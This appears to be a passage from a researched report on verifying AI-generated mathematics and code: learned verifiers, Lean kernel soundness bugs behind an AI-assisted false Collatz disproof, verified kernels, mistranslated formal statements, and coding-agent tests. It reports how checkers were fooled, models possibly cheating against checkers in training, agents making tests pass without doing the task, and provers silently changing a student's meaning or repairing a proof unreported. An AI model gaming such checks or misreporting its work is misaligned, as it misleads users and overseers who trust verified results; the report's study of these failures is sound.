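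The full method would also have cost about $650 per AIME question at the prices of the time, or about $200 with weak candidates discarded early. Each score in the table comes from a single run, and 15 questions are too few to measure the AIME gain precisely. On one group of olympiad questions, self-checking did slightly worse than choosing the most frequent answer. The experiment did not test the checker against answers written to fool it.

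Comparison can also take less compute. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small verifier that takes as input the generator's internal activity for all the candidates together, instead of scoring each one alone. It improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over strong alternatives.

### Tools and caution

Another way to improve a learned verifier is to give part of its work to code. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) tests this with very small language models, which fail even at checking sums. The model first writes a short program that repeats the calculations in an answer, and the system discards the answer if the results disagree. A learned scorer then rates the remaining answers. With 64 samples and this filter, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved more MATH-500 problems than an 8-billion-parameter one did with a single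 answer. A 1-billion-parameter scorer with the filter also outperformed an 8-billion-parameter scorer without it. Adding the code took only about as much extra computation as making the scorer 1.14 times as large.

The filter lowered accuracy on geometry and on the hardest problems. The program runs the calculation correctly, but the learned model still chooses which calculation to run, so the check can run correctly and still test the wrong thing. The filter also cannot recover a right answer that it has wrongly rejected, which does the most harm when there are few samples. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of problems with one attempt, but only 25.1% when a language-model judge had to approve the repair first.

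In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) kept the reward model as the scorer but lowered its scores for unusual answers, where it is more likely to be wrong. They trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activity. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unlike those in the network's training data, so the system subtracts a penalty proportional to the error from the answer's score. Llama-3.2-3B generated the answers. The table shows accuracy at the best number of samples and at 512 samples.

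| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, the only benchmark whose questions the researchers used to train the small network. On the other two benchmarks, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. This suggests that the reward model already judged answers poorly on those benchmarks, and that the penalty might help a better one less. Preferring typical answers can also make the system reject the right answer on hard problems, where that answer may be unusual, as it was for the AIME problem that Gemini solved once in 200 attempts.

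## Can a false proof pass a formal proof checker?

A formal proof checker can accept an invalid proof if the checker has a bug. In July 2026, an invalid proof made with AI assistance passed Lean's kernel and a second, independently written checker by exploiting a different bug in each. A learned judge may accept a wrong answer because it resembles a right one, but a proof checker avoids this kind of error by applying fixed rules to every step.

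### How Lean separates finding from checking

In Lean, a person or a model writes *source text*, which can spell out each step or name a search procedure to try. A large program called the *elaborator* runs any such procedures, fills in whatever the author left out and produces a *proof term*, a complete record of the argument in Lean's basic logic. The kernel then checks the term.

In this logic every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. Take the statement that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". One proof term is

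fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩

This function takes a proof h of "P and Q", splits it into its two halves and joins them in the opposite order. The kernel computes the type of each piece, checks that the whole turns any proof of "P and Q" into a proof of "Q and P", and accepts it. If a model had written ⟨h.left, h.right⟩ instead, the first half would have been a proof of P where a proof of Q was required, and the kernel would have rejected the term however convincing the source text looked.

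Longer proofs use one rule over and over. If f turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a is a proof of A, then applying f to a gives a proof of B. The two versions of A don't have to match letter for letter:

f : A → B,  a : A′,  A ≡ A′  ⟹  f a : B

The sign ≡ means that A and A′ are the same once the kernel has computed them, as "2 + 2 is even" and "4 is even" are. The kernel makes many of these comparisons and also checks every new type that a file defines. A bug in the code for either task can make the kernel accept a false proof.

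If the kernel has no such mistakes, the model's blind spots only waste time. A model with a blind spot covering a whole area of mathematics will write terms with the wrong types, and the kernel will reject them all, so the user gets no proof rather than a wrong one.

Mathematicians now depend heavily on this guarantee because AI systems produce proofs that nobody could read. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about sphere packing took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's 2026 formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and has 13 million lines.

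### What one hole is worth

A kernel is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. People who look for soundness bugs usually try to prove False, a statement that has no proof in a sound system. A proof of False can be extended to prove any other statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

Someone who knows a hole in the kernel can use it to prove any theorem and also its opposite, whereas a missing test only lets through wrong answers to particular problems. The false acceptance rate may still be close to zero for a model that is only trying to prove theorems, since it would have to find the hole by accident, but the rate is practically 100% for an attacker who knows about it.

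A false proof could pass because of a fault in the rules of the logic or in the program that applies them. Hales points to a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate standard set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce one in the extended set theory. This gives mathematicians some reassurance about the rules, but the program could still apply them incorrectly.

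### Guarding against a dishonest file

An attacker may be able to make a false proof look valid without finding a flaw in the kernel. A Lean file can run its own programs while the elaborator processes it, which is called *metaprogramming*. Mathematicians use this to add notation and automation, but an attacker could use it to change what the word "theorem" does or to tamper with the kernel's memory. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's forum in December that an AI might exploit such quirks to make a proof look believable, though this had been rare so far.

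*Comparator* is a tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors. The user puts the theorem's statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access, then exports the statements and proof terms as plain data, which cannot run code. It compares the exported statement with the trusted one, checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and has a kernel check the proof terms in a fresh process.

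A second kernel can check the same exported data. Chris Bailey wrote one called nanoda in the programming language Rust. Mario Carneiro is writing another, lean4lean, in Lean itself, and plans to prove that it is correct. If several kernels check the data, an attacker needs a false proof that all of them accept.

A serious bug can stay in a kernel through many releases. VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected by the bug behind the July case.

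### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Repeating the procedure from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. According to the conjecture, every starting number eventually reaches 1. Mathematicians had tested an enormous number of cases without finding an exception, but the question was still open in July 2026.

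On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug as issue 14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean.

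The bug was in how the kernel handles nested types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into simpler ones before checking it. The translation could drop parts of the definition, which the kernel then never checked. The elaborator does check those parts, so ordinary source text could not trigger the bug, but a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel could.

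nanoda checks the parts that the official kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, a failure to verify a name in another kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported this, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof passed a version of nanoda that was a week old. It placed an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in exactly the spot that the official kernel never checked.

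An up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Comparator would not have rejected it using the official kernel alone, because the bad definition survived the export, according to the release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Lean4lean would not have helped either, because Carneiro had ported the official kernel's code for this task, including the bug. De Moura expects that the attempt to prove lean4lean correct would have exposed the bug once it reached that code.

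It is unclear how one proof came to use both bugs so soon after the nanoda bug was found. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the proof needed two separate bugs. This is a good argument for accidental errors, since a mistake that rarely slips past either kernel will almost never slip past both if their bugs are unrelated. An attacker, however, can look for a bug in each kernel separately and then build one proof that uses both. Combining the two may be fairly easy with a bug like the one in Lean, which leaves a spot entirely unchecked. The second kernel still helps because the attacker must find another bug, but it helps much less than multiplying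 the two small probabilities would suggest.

### How much should a kernel contain?

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic, that Lean's kernel contains too much. Its built-in rules cover complicated things like nested types, and a bug in any of these rules can make the system unsound.

Isabelle and a related system, HOL Light, start from a small logic and construct such types out of it. This work, which Paulson calls "honest toil" after Bertrand Russell, is slow and tedious, but it has to happen only once and takes place outside the kernel. If the construction contains a mistake, the kernel rejects it, so the mistake cannot lead to a contradiction.

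Paulson also thinks storing proof terms is wasteful. In the older design that HOL Light follows, the programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem. The kernel checks each step and can then discard it. Defenders of proof terms reply that a second checker can recheck a stored term, but Paulson knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. For users who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, the similar HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to write.

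De Moura blames the program rather than Lean's logic, and defends proof terms because they let a separate process check a proof without trusting anything that produced it. For the same reason, de Moura rejects the suggestion to restrict metaprogramming in Lean. An attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or change the computer's memory, so the kernel must itself reject bad definitions.

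Paulson's post appeared on July 30, two days before de Moura explained that a newer version of nanoda would have caught the proof. Over the next few weeks, people using AI models found further bugs, which provided more evidence on second checkers.

### The bugs of July and August

The first of the summer's bugs came to light shortly before Kumar's. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), released on July 22, fixed it. The bug let a malicious metaprogram make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only if the metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel. A program in that position already had more direct ways to cheat, so the bug gave attackers no new ability. Comparator was not vulnerable to it.

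After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean developers search for more bugs with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. The release notes *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) list the results, along with many checks the developers added as a precaution. The table shows six of the faults that could lead to a false proof, all of which people found with help from AI.

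| Fault | Fix released | Protection from other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Stray variables in some definitions | July 22 | comparator not affected |
| Unchecked parts of nested types (Collatz) | July 28 | current nanoda rejects the proof |
| Failure to recognize some types as statements | August 10 | nanoda catches it |
| Comparisons that depended on earlier comparisons | August 21 | nanoda catches both known exploits |
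| Failure to reject a malformed type | August 21 | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| Overflow in a counter that manages memory | August 21 | nanoda not affected |

The last five of these faults mattered to someone checking another person's proof in a separate process. An up-to-date nanoda would have stopped four of those five. Paulson's remark about second checkers therefore no longer holds, although researchers built these exploits to test Lean, and nobody had tried to pass them off as real theorems.

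The malformed-type fault is the exception, because both programs accepted the same false proof. Programs written by different people can therefore share a fault. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected the proof.

The list only partly supports Paulson's view of kernel size. The Collatz bug was in the kind of built-in feature that Paulson would move out of the kernel. But the memory counter belongs to the *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, so a smaller logic would not have prevented that bug. To exploit it, a proof had to make the counter run past its 32-bit limit on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The developers also switched to a newer version of an outside library for arithmetic on very large numbers, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

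*Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that all three bugs fixed in August needed a deliberately constructed input to trigger them. A mathematician writing ordinary proofs would not run into them. VulnCheck rated the Collatz bug medium severity, 6.8 out of 10.

### Faults outside the kernel

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits presented a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean had apparently checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that this was not a kernel bug. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and a proof can use compiled code to run a long calculation and take the result as an axiom. This is faster than calculating in the kernel, but the user must also trust the compiler and the runtime.

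While testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, the researchers found a function for extracting part of a text whose compiled code didn't match its definition in Lean's logic. Given an extremely large starting position, the function should return an empty text according to the definition, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

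A Lean developer had a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the rest of the mismatch was fixed within five days. Even without a fix, a careful user could detect the trick by having Lean list the axioms that the theorem depends on, because the list included an extra axiom besides the standard three. Comparator would also reject the proof if it permitted only those three.

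In an earlier case, AI agents wrote a file compression program, lean-zip, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is about recovering the original data by decompressing the compressed version, as kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes. The blog's author then ran the program 105 million times on test inputs with Claude's help. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the result, which was no memory errors in the program's own code and two bugs outside the part that the proofs cover. One of those bugs was in Lean's runtime.

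In both cases, proof checking had removed a large class of errors from the part of the system it covered, and the remaining weaknesses were in the surrounding software.

### Kernels with a proof of their own

Testing can find bugs in a kernel but cannot show that none are left, so Breitner set out to build a checker that would come with a proof of its own soundness. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a first attempt, in which the checker justified each step within a simple version of set theory. It could eventually handle a sizeable part of Lean's mathematical library, but it was too slow for practical use.

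That attempt also produced a tool that rebuilds any Lean type definition from a few very basic types and proves, as ordinary Lean theorems, that the rebuilt type behaves as it should. This is close to the honest toil that Paulson recommends. According to the release notes, the tool catches both exploits of the faulty comparisons.

This work eventually produced a kernel called con-leche. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that one can interpret the accepted statements as true statements about sets. False has no such interpretation, so if con-leche runs as written, it can never accept a proof of False. The extra assurance does not slow checking. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks Lean's whole mathematical library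 in about 100 seconds on eight threads, with 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The guarantee holds only if the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The guarantee also depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked con-leche's proof. A bug in that kernel could have hidden a mistake, though this seems unlikely to have happened by accident, given how contrived a proof had to be to trigger the known bugs.

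The compiler and runtime must also run con-leche correctly. To reduce the risk that they don't, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure. The translation, con-ron, runs on different supporting software, so to pass both checkers, a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in Lean's compiler or runtime and a matching flaw in Rust's.

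Lean 4.35, released in October 2026, includes both of these kernels, nanoda, and lean4lean. A single command checks a proof with all four, the official kernel, and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. By early December, Breitner had counted 36 checkers in a public collection that tests them against known exploits. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, the people who rushed to check it used con-leche.

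Checking a proof with more kernels does not help when the theorem is misstated. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) submitted a proof of a deliberately misstated version of a famous conjecture to an online version of comparator. All six of its kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since it was valid for the statement as written.

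Size is another practical limit. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the blog, ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He could finish only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Another Lean project has passed 50 million lines, and de Moura acknowledges that the current method of exporting proofs to outside kernels does not work at this scale. The largest AI-written proofs are therefore the hardest to check with several kernels, and they are also the ones people are least able to read.

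### A bet on the next false proof

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will fool Lean's experts within a year. Max, who has a background in formal methods and cybersecurity, bet that one will. Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean's mathematical library, bet against it. To count, the proof must pass comparator and attract attention on the Lean community's forum, for example by claiming an important result. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time examining it, and its flaw must go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. The flaw can come from a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

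They both think that people will find more bugs in Lean and that some AI model will cheat. Max expects cheating because AI companies train models to prove theorems in Lean, and models trained against a checker tend to find ways around it. Max adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found their Lean bugs when people asked them to look or while trying to score well in training. De Moura's account suggests that the first group of bugs came from a deliberate search, since Selsam was using a cybersecurity model to help the developers.

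Thomas is counting on experts to examine a suspicious proof after it appears. They can do this safely and in many different ways because the attacker's exported proof is plain data that cannot run code. In the Collatz case, writing out the bad definition as ordinary source text produces an error. Metaprograms that tamper with Lean need certain unusual commands, which a text search can often find. Thomas worries most about a small exploit inside a very large proof, because models can now write 100 million lines.

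The Collatz proof probably would not have won Max the bet. Max concedes that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat, but predicts that a later one will be harder to spot.

As of December 3, Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked, only "publicity stunts" arranged to look that way. The verified kernels also make a successful exploit less likely than it was in July, but they don't catch subtly wrong statements, which would also win Max the bet.

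## Does a checked proof establish what people wanted to know?

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant, so a correct proof may prove the wrong theorem. Only contrived inputs triggered the kernel bugs of 2026, but wrong statements often appear in ordinary work.

### How a theorem becomes trivial

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on a standard theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints.) A faithful formal version takes a non-empty compact set K and a continuous function f, and concludes:

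there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

A translator who swaps the two halves gets:

for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x)

The faithful version needs a single x that works for every y. In the swapped version, x can depend on y, so the proof takes one step, choosing x = y. This works for any function on any non-empty set, including f(x) = x on the whole real line, which has no maximum. The theorem still assumes that the set is compact and the function is continuous, but the proof never uses either assumption.

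Leaving out "non-empty" has the opposite effect. An empty set contains no x, so the theorem becomes false and nobody can prove it.

Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. In Lean, anything divided by zero is zero, so x = 0 solves the equation 1/x = 0, which has no solution in ordinary mathematics. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

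Trying to prove a statement therefore catches mistakes that make it false, because the attempt fails, but misses mistakes that make it too easy, because the attempt succeeds and the result looks good.

Mistakes that make a formal statement too easy distort a prover's results most when the problems are hard. Suppose 10% of a set of statements are trivial by mistake and the prover solves all of those. If the rest are textbook exercises and it solves 90% of them, about 11% of its successes are proofs of trivial statements. If the rest are open problems and it solves 5% of them, that share rises to 69%.

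### How often translation changes the meaning

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often models mistranslate mathematics into Lean. It tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. A translation passed if Lean accepted it as well-formed and two language models from different families agreed that it kept the meaning. The best-equipped system, an agent with tools, produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of the statements but passing translations for only 57.7%. People reviewed every translation that the two language models had rejected and confirmed errors in the translations of 23.8% of the 227 statements. These made up more than a quarter of the translations that Lean had accepted.

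Most of the agent's advantage in producing well-formed Lean came from seeing Lean's error messages and trying again. Nearly half of the extra translations this produced failed the test of whether they kept the original meaning. The agent was searching for text that Lean would accept, and changing the meaning was one way to get it.

*The Faithfulness Gap* reports that 19% of translations changed the meaning of the original in a small pilot on graduate-level analysis. *LeanSide* (2026) reports a lower rate for a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step, but the errors were more common where they matter most, in the students' incorrect steps. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't fit. Lean cannot express such a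 product, so the system revised its translation until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's mistake. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even where the student was wrong.

The error rate is 3.5% across all 1,155 steps but 19% on the incorrect steps, which are the ones a checker is supposed to catch.

One remedy is to test the formal statement itself. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) checks which of a set of auxiliary theorems the statement implies and which imply it. Its verdicts agreed with experts' 98.8% of the time. For the maximum theorem, a test might check whether the statement directly gives an upper bound for f on K, which the swapped version does not. But someone has to prepare correct auxiliary theorems.

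In advanced mathematics, even reading a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work, because its meaning depends on every definition it uses. In 2026, Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. According to Buzzard's blog, Xena, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list.

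Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for many possible mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. A definition that let in too many groups would be harder to notice, because it would make the theorem easier to prove.

### Vague and misread problems

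Sometimes the fault is in the original statement of a problem, before anyone translates it into Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of open problems stated in Lean and sorts the collection's misstatements by origin. A translator may get a clear statement wrong, the original may leave out details, or the original may differ from what its author intended.

Problem 978 on the mathematician Paul Erdős's list asked whether the values f(n) of a certain kind of polynomial are (k−2)-power-free infinitely often, meaning that no prime raised to the power k−2 divides them. Attempts to state this in Lean showed that the question needed extra conditions. For example, if some prime to that power divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. A mathematician would assume such cases are excluded, but a formal statement has to exclude them explicitly. The formalization project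 periodically runs AI provers on its statements, and a suspiciously easy solution can lead it to revise one.

Lean checked a proof for Erdős Problem 728, but the problem was vague, so people had to decide which question the proof needed to answer. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that a user named Barreto obtained an AI solution to one reading of the problem, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that reading. Forum participants then settled on the version they thought he had intended. On January 5, 2026, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to that version, and it could. This became the first Erdős problem recognized as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution in the literature.

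*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind survey in which graders marked 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". The paper argues that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. Such a proof rules out invalid arguments, but it may still answer a misread version of the question.

Benchmarks also contain translation errors. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that one of the competition problems in miniF2F was unprovable because of a missing pair of parentheses. Another was easier than the original because it gave the prover three assumptions that the human contestants in 1990 did not have. A prover's score on such a benchmark therefore depends partly on how accurately the problems were translated.

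### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

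According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, so their error did not get past a Lean check. The withdrawals are also weak evidence of how well Lean code protects the other papers. A single mistake caused all three, so they count as one observation, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code anyway.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days after the release that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. A month later, Buzzard reported that in about 38 of 290 cases the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem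 in its Lean code is not the conjecture but Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement.

Buzzard thinks anyone who hears that "the proof is checked in Lean" should first ask whether the formal statement matches the written one, and then whether the code compiles. By mid-November, nobody had done these checks systematically for many of OpenAI's papers, although Buzzard had no reason to expect them to fail.

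The checks are harder for a large batch of papers than for one famous problem, as Timothy Chow pointed out in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, the forum discussion that Rute (2025) started. A trusted person can write the formal statement of a well-known conjecture once for everyone to reuse, but the average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version of an arbitrary lemma from a new preprint matches the original.

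### When Lean checks a different proof

Even if the formal statement is faithful, a checked proof doesn't show that the written proof is right, because the translator may have found a different one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof incorrectly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean had not checked the written proof.

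They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof, from September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma bounds the solution φ of an auxiliary equation in terms of a given function F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. The two versions are then:

Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

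Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K depend on m but not on F. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control over one more derivative of F. It also uses a different infinite sum. In a later step, both the bound and the argument for it differ from the paper's.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether solutions can break down, but the Lean code gives no support to someone who wants to reuse the lemma with m + 4 derivatives. This difference matters more now that, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes, mathematicians use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up in a form others can follow.

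Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This rules out a method that works for all texts, but it does not show how often a good translator will fail on a particular paper.

An AI prover can also repair a flawed proof without reporting the change. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, turned into Lean. The researchers noticed only afterwards that a function in the draft, which was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs, did not always do so. This confused them, because Lean had already accepted the proof. They translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics and found that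 Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked. Without that extra step, they could have published a true theorem with a broken proof and a Lean file that seemed to verify that proof.

### Programs that come with proofs

For software, a proof covers only the properties in the specification. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a function that decides how much to shrink a problem in each round of a cryptographic test. An AI prover showed that the result never exceeds a set maximum and never overshoots the final target. Later rounds depend on both facts. But a function that always returned zero, and so never shrank the problem, would also satisfy both theorems. In this project the AI handled many routine proofs, but people still chose what to prove.

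The lean-zip study on kirancodes.me shows a similar gap. The theorem about recovering compressed data covers anything under one gigabyte, but not a malicious file that lean-zip did not create. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know about the proofs. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that try many varied inputs, for about 19 hours. The 105 million runs found two faults outside the verified code and no memory fault in it.

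A 156-byte archive could trigger either fault if it listed an enormous size for a file inside it. No theorems covered the part of lean-zip that reads archives, and that part passed the listed size along without comparing it with the real one. When the listed size was a few exabytes, the program ran out of memory and crashed.

The largest possible size, 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, triggered a fault in Lean's runtime. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own records, and the total wrapped around to 23 because it exceeded 64 bits. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes regardless of the file's length, so reading the file could overwrite other memory. A specification that required the archive reader to check sizes would have prevented the crash and also stopped this archive from reaching the runtime fault.

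In February 2026, CE Labs and Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptography, had a dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library with formally verified parts that CE Labs develops. Symbolic Software had published several vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. It said one of the faults was in a fallback for certain platforms and another was in an unverified wrapper.

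Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reports three faults in the specification and proofs for ML-KEM, an encryption standard. The specification had a wrong rounding constant, so decompressing zero gave 832 in the simplest case instead of zero. It also left out a conversion and so added numbers in two incompatible representations. The third fault was a lemma stating that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, always fit in a single bit.

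A proof checker would have rejected that lemma, but the default build settings *admitted* the module containing it, accepting its proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software found no automated process in the project that ever turned on the full check. Yet the project's status page listed the module as fully verified.

These findings refute the claim that someone had proved the code correct. They do not refute CE Labs' statement about bugs in the code, because the running code was correct in both places where the specification was wrong. This account of CE Labs' position relies on passages its critics quoted, so CE Labs may have had a fuller answer. Admitted proofs are easier to fix than wrong specifications, because a program can list them. Comparing the specification with the published standard revealed the rounding error, although running the specification on a single zero would have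 been enough.

### Errors that formalization exposed

Writing mathematics in Lean can reveal mistakes that reading it does not. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days translating almost an entire paper into Lean. On the second day, the translation exposed gaps in the arguments for two cases. Several independent AI reviews had missed these gaps. The model then repaired both the arguments and the Lean code.

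Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, saw something similar in software. Monad accepts transactions before it has the latest account balances, so each account keeps a reserve for fees. The company wanted to prove that accounts can pay the fee for every accepted transaction. One proposed design let users change the size of their reserve after a delay, and in some cases it accepted transactions whose fees the account could not pay.

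In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 missed this bug when it reviewed the design, but found it when it tried to write a proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported bugs that did not exist, then found the real one after reading a proof of an older design. GPT-5.4 found it by review alone, as did Claude Opus 4.8 in June. Stronger models may therefore need less help from a proof, but Category Labs warns that it ran too few trials to be sure.

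A completed proof failed to catch another bug because it covered a mathematical model of the design, and the C++ program behaved differently from that model. The bug crashed one computer on the test network. Claude Opus 4.8 missed it in repeated reviews of the code. When given a formal specification of the function and asked to sketch a proof, the model missed the bug again and wrote a bogus proof. It found the bug only when Category Labs asked it to look for a counterexample to the specification, so changing the request may have mattered as much as providing the specification.

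Category Labs reports that models often need days to produce a full proof, and that the statement they are working on sometimes turns out to be false. The same models often find a counterexample immediately when asked for one directly.

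## Do tests catch what coding agents get wrong?

Most software has no formal specification to verify it against, so a coding agent usually has to rely on tests. Running them removes many of the agent's errors, but code that passes can still be wrong, because the tests may not cover the faulty behaviour or the agent may have made them pass without doing the task. More thorough tests help with incomplete coverage, but preventing the agent from exploiting the tests also requires limits on what it can see and change.

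### The edit-and-test loop

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read files, edit them and run commands. Given a bug report, it finds the relevant code, edits it and runs the project's tests. If they fail, it reads the error messages and edits again until the tests pass or it runs out of time.

If the model remembers a library function by the wrong name, the program crashes, the error message names the missing function, and the agent looks up the right one. Drawing more samples would not help if the model used the wrong name in every draft, but the error message gives it new information. Running tests also catches a change that breaks an older feature, if someone wrote a test for that feature.

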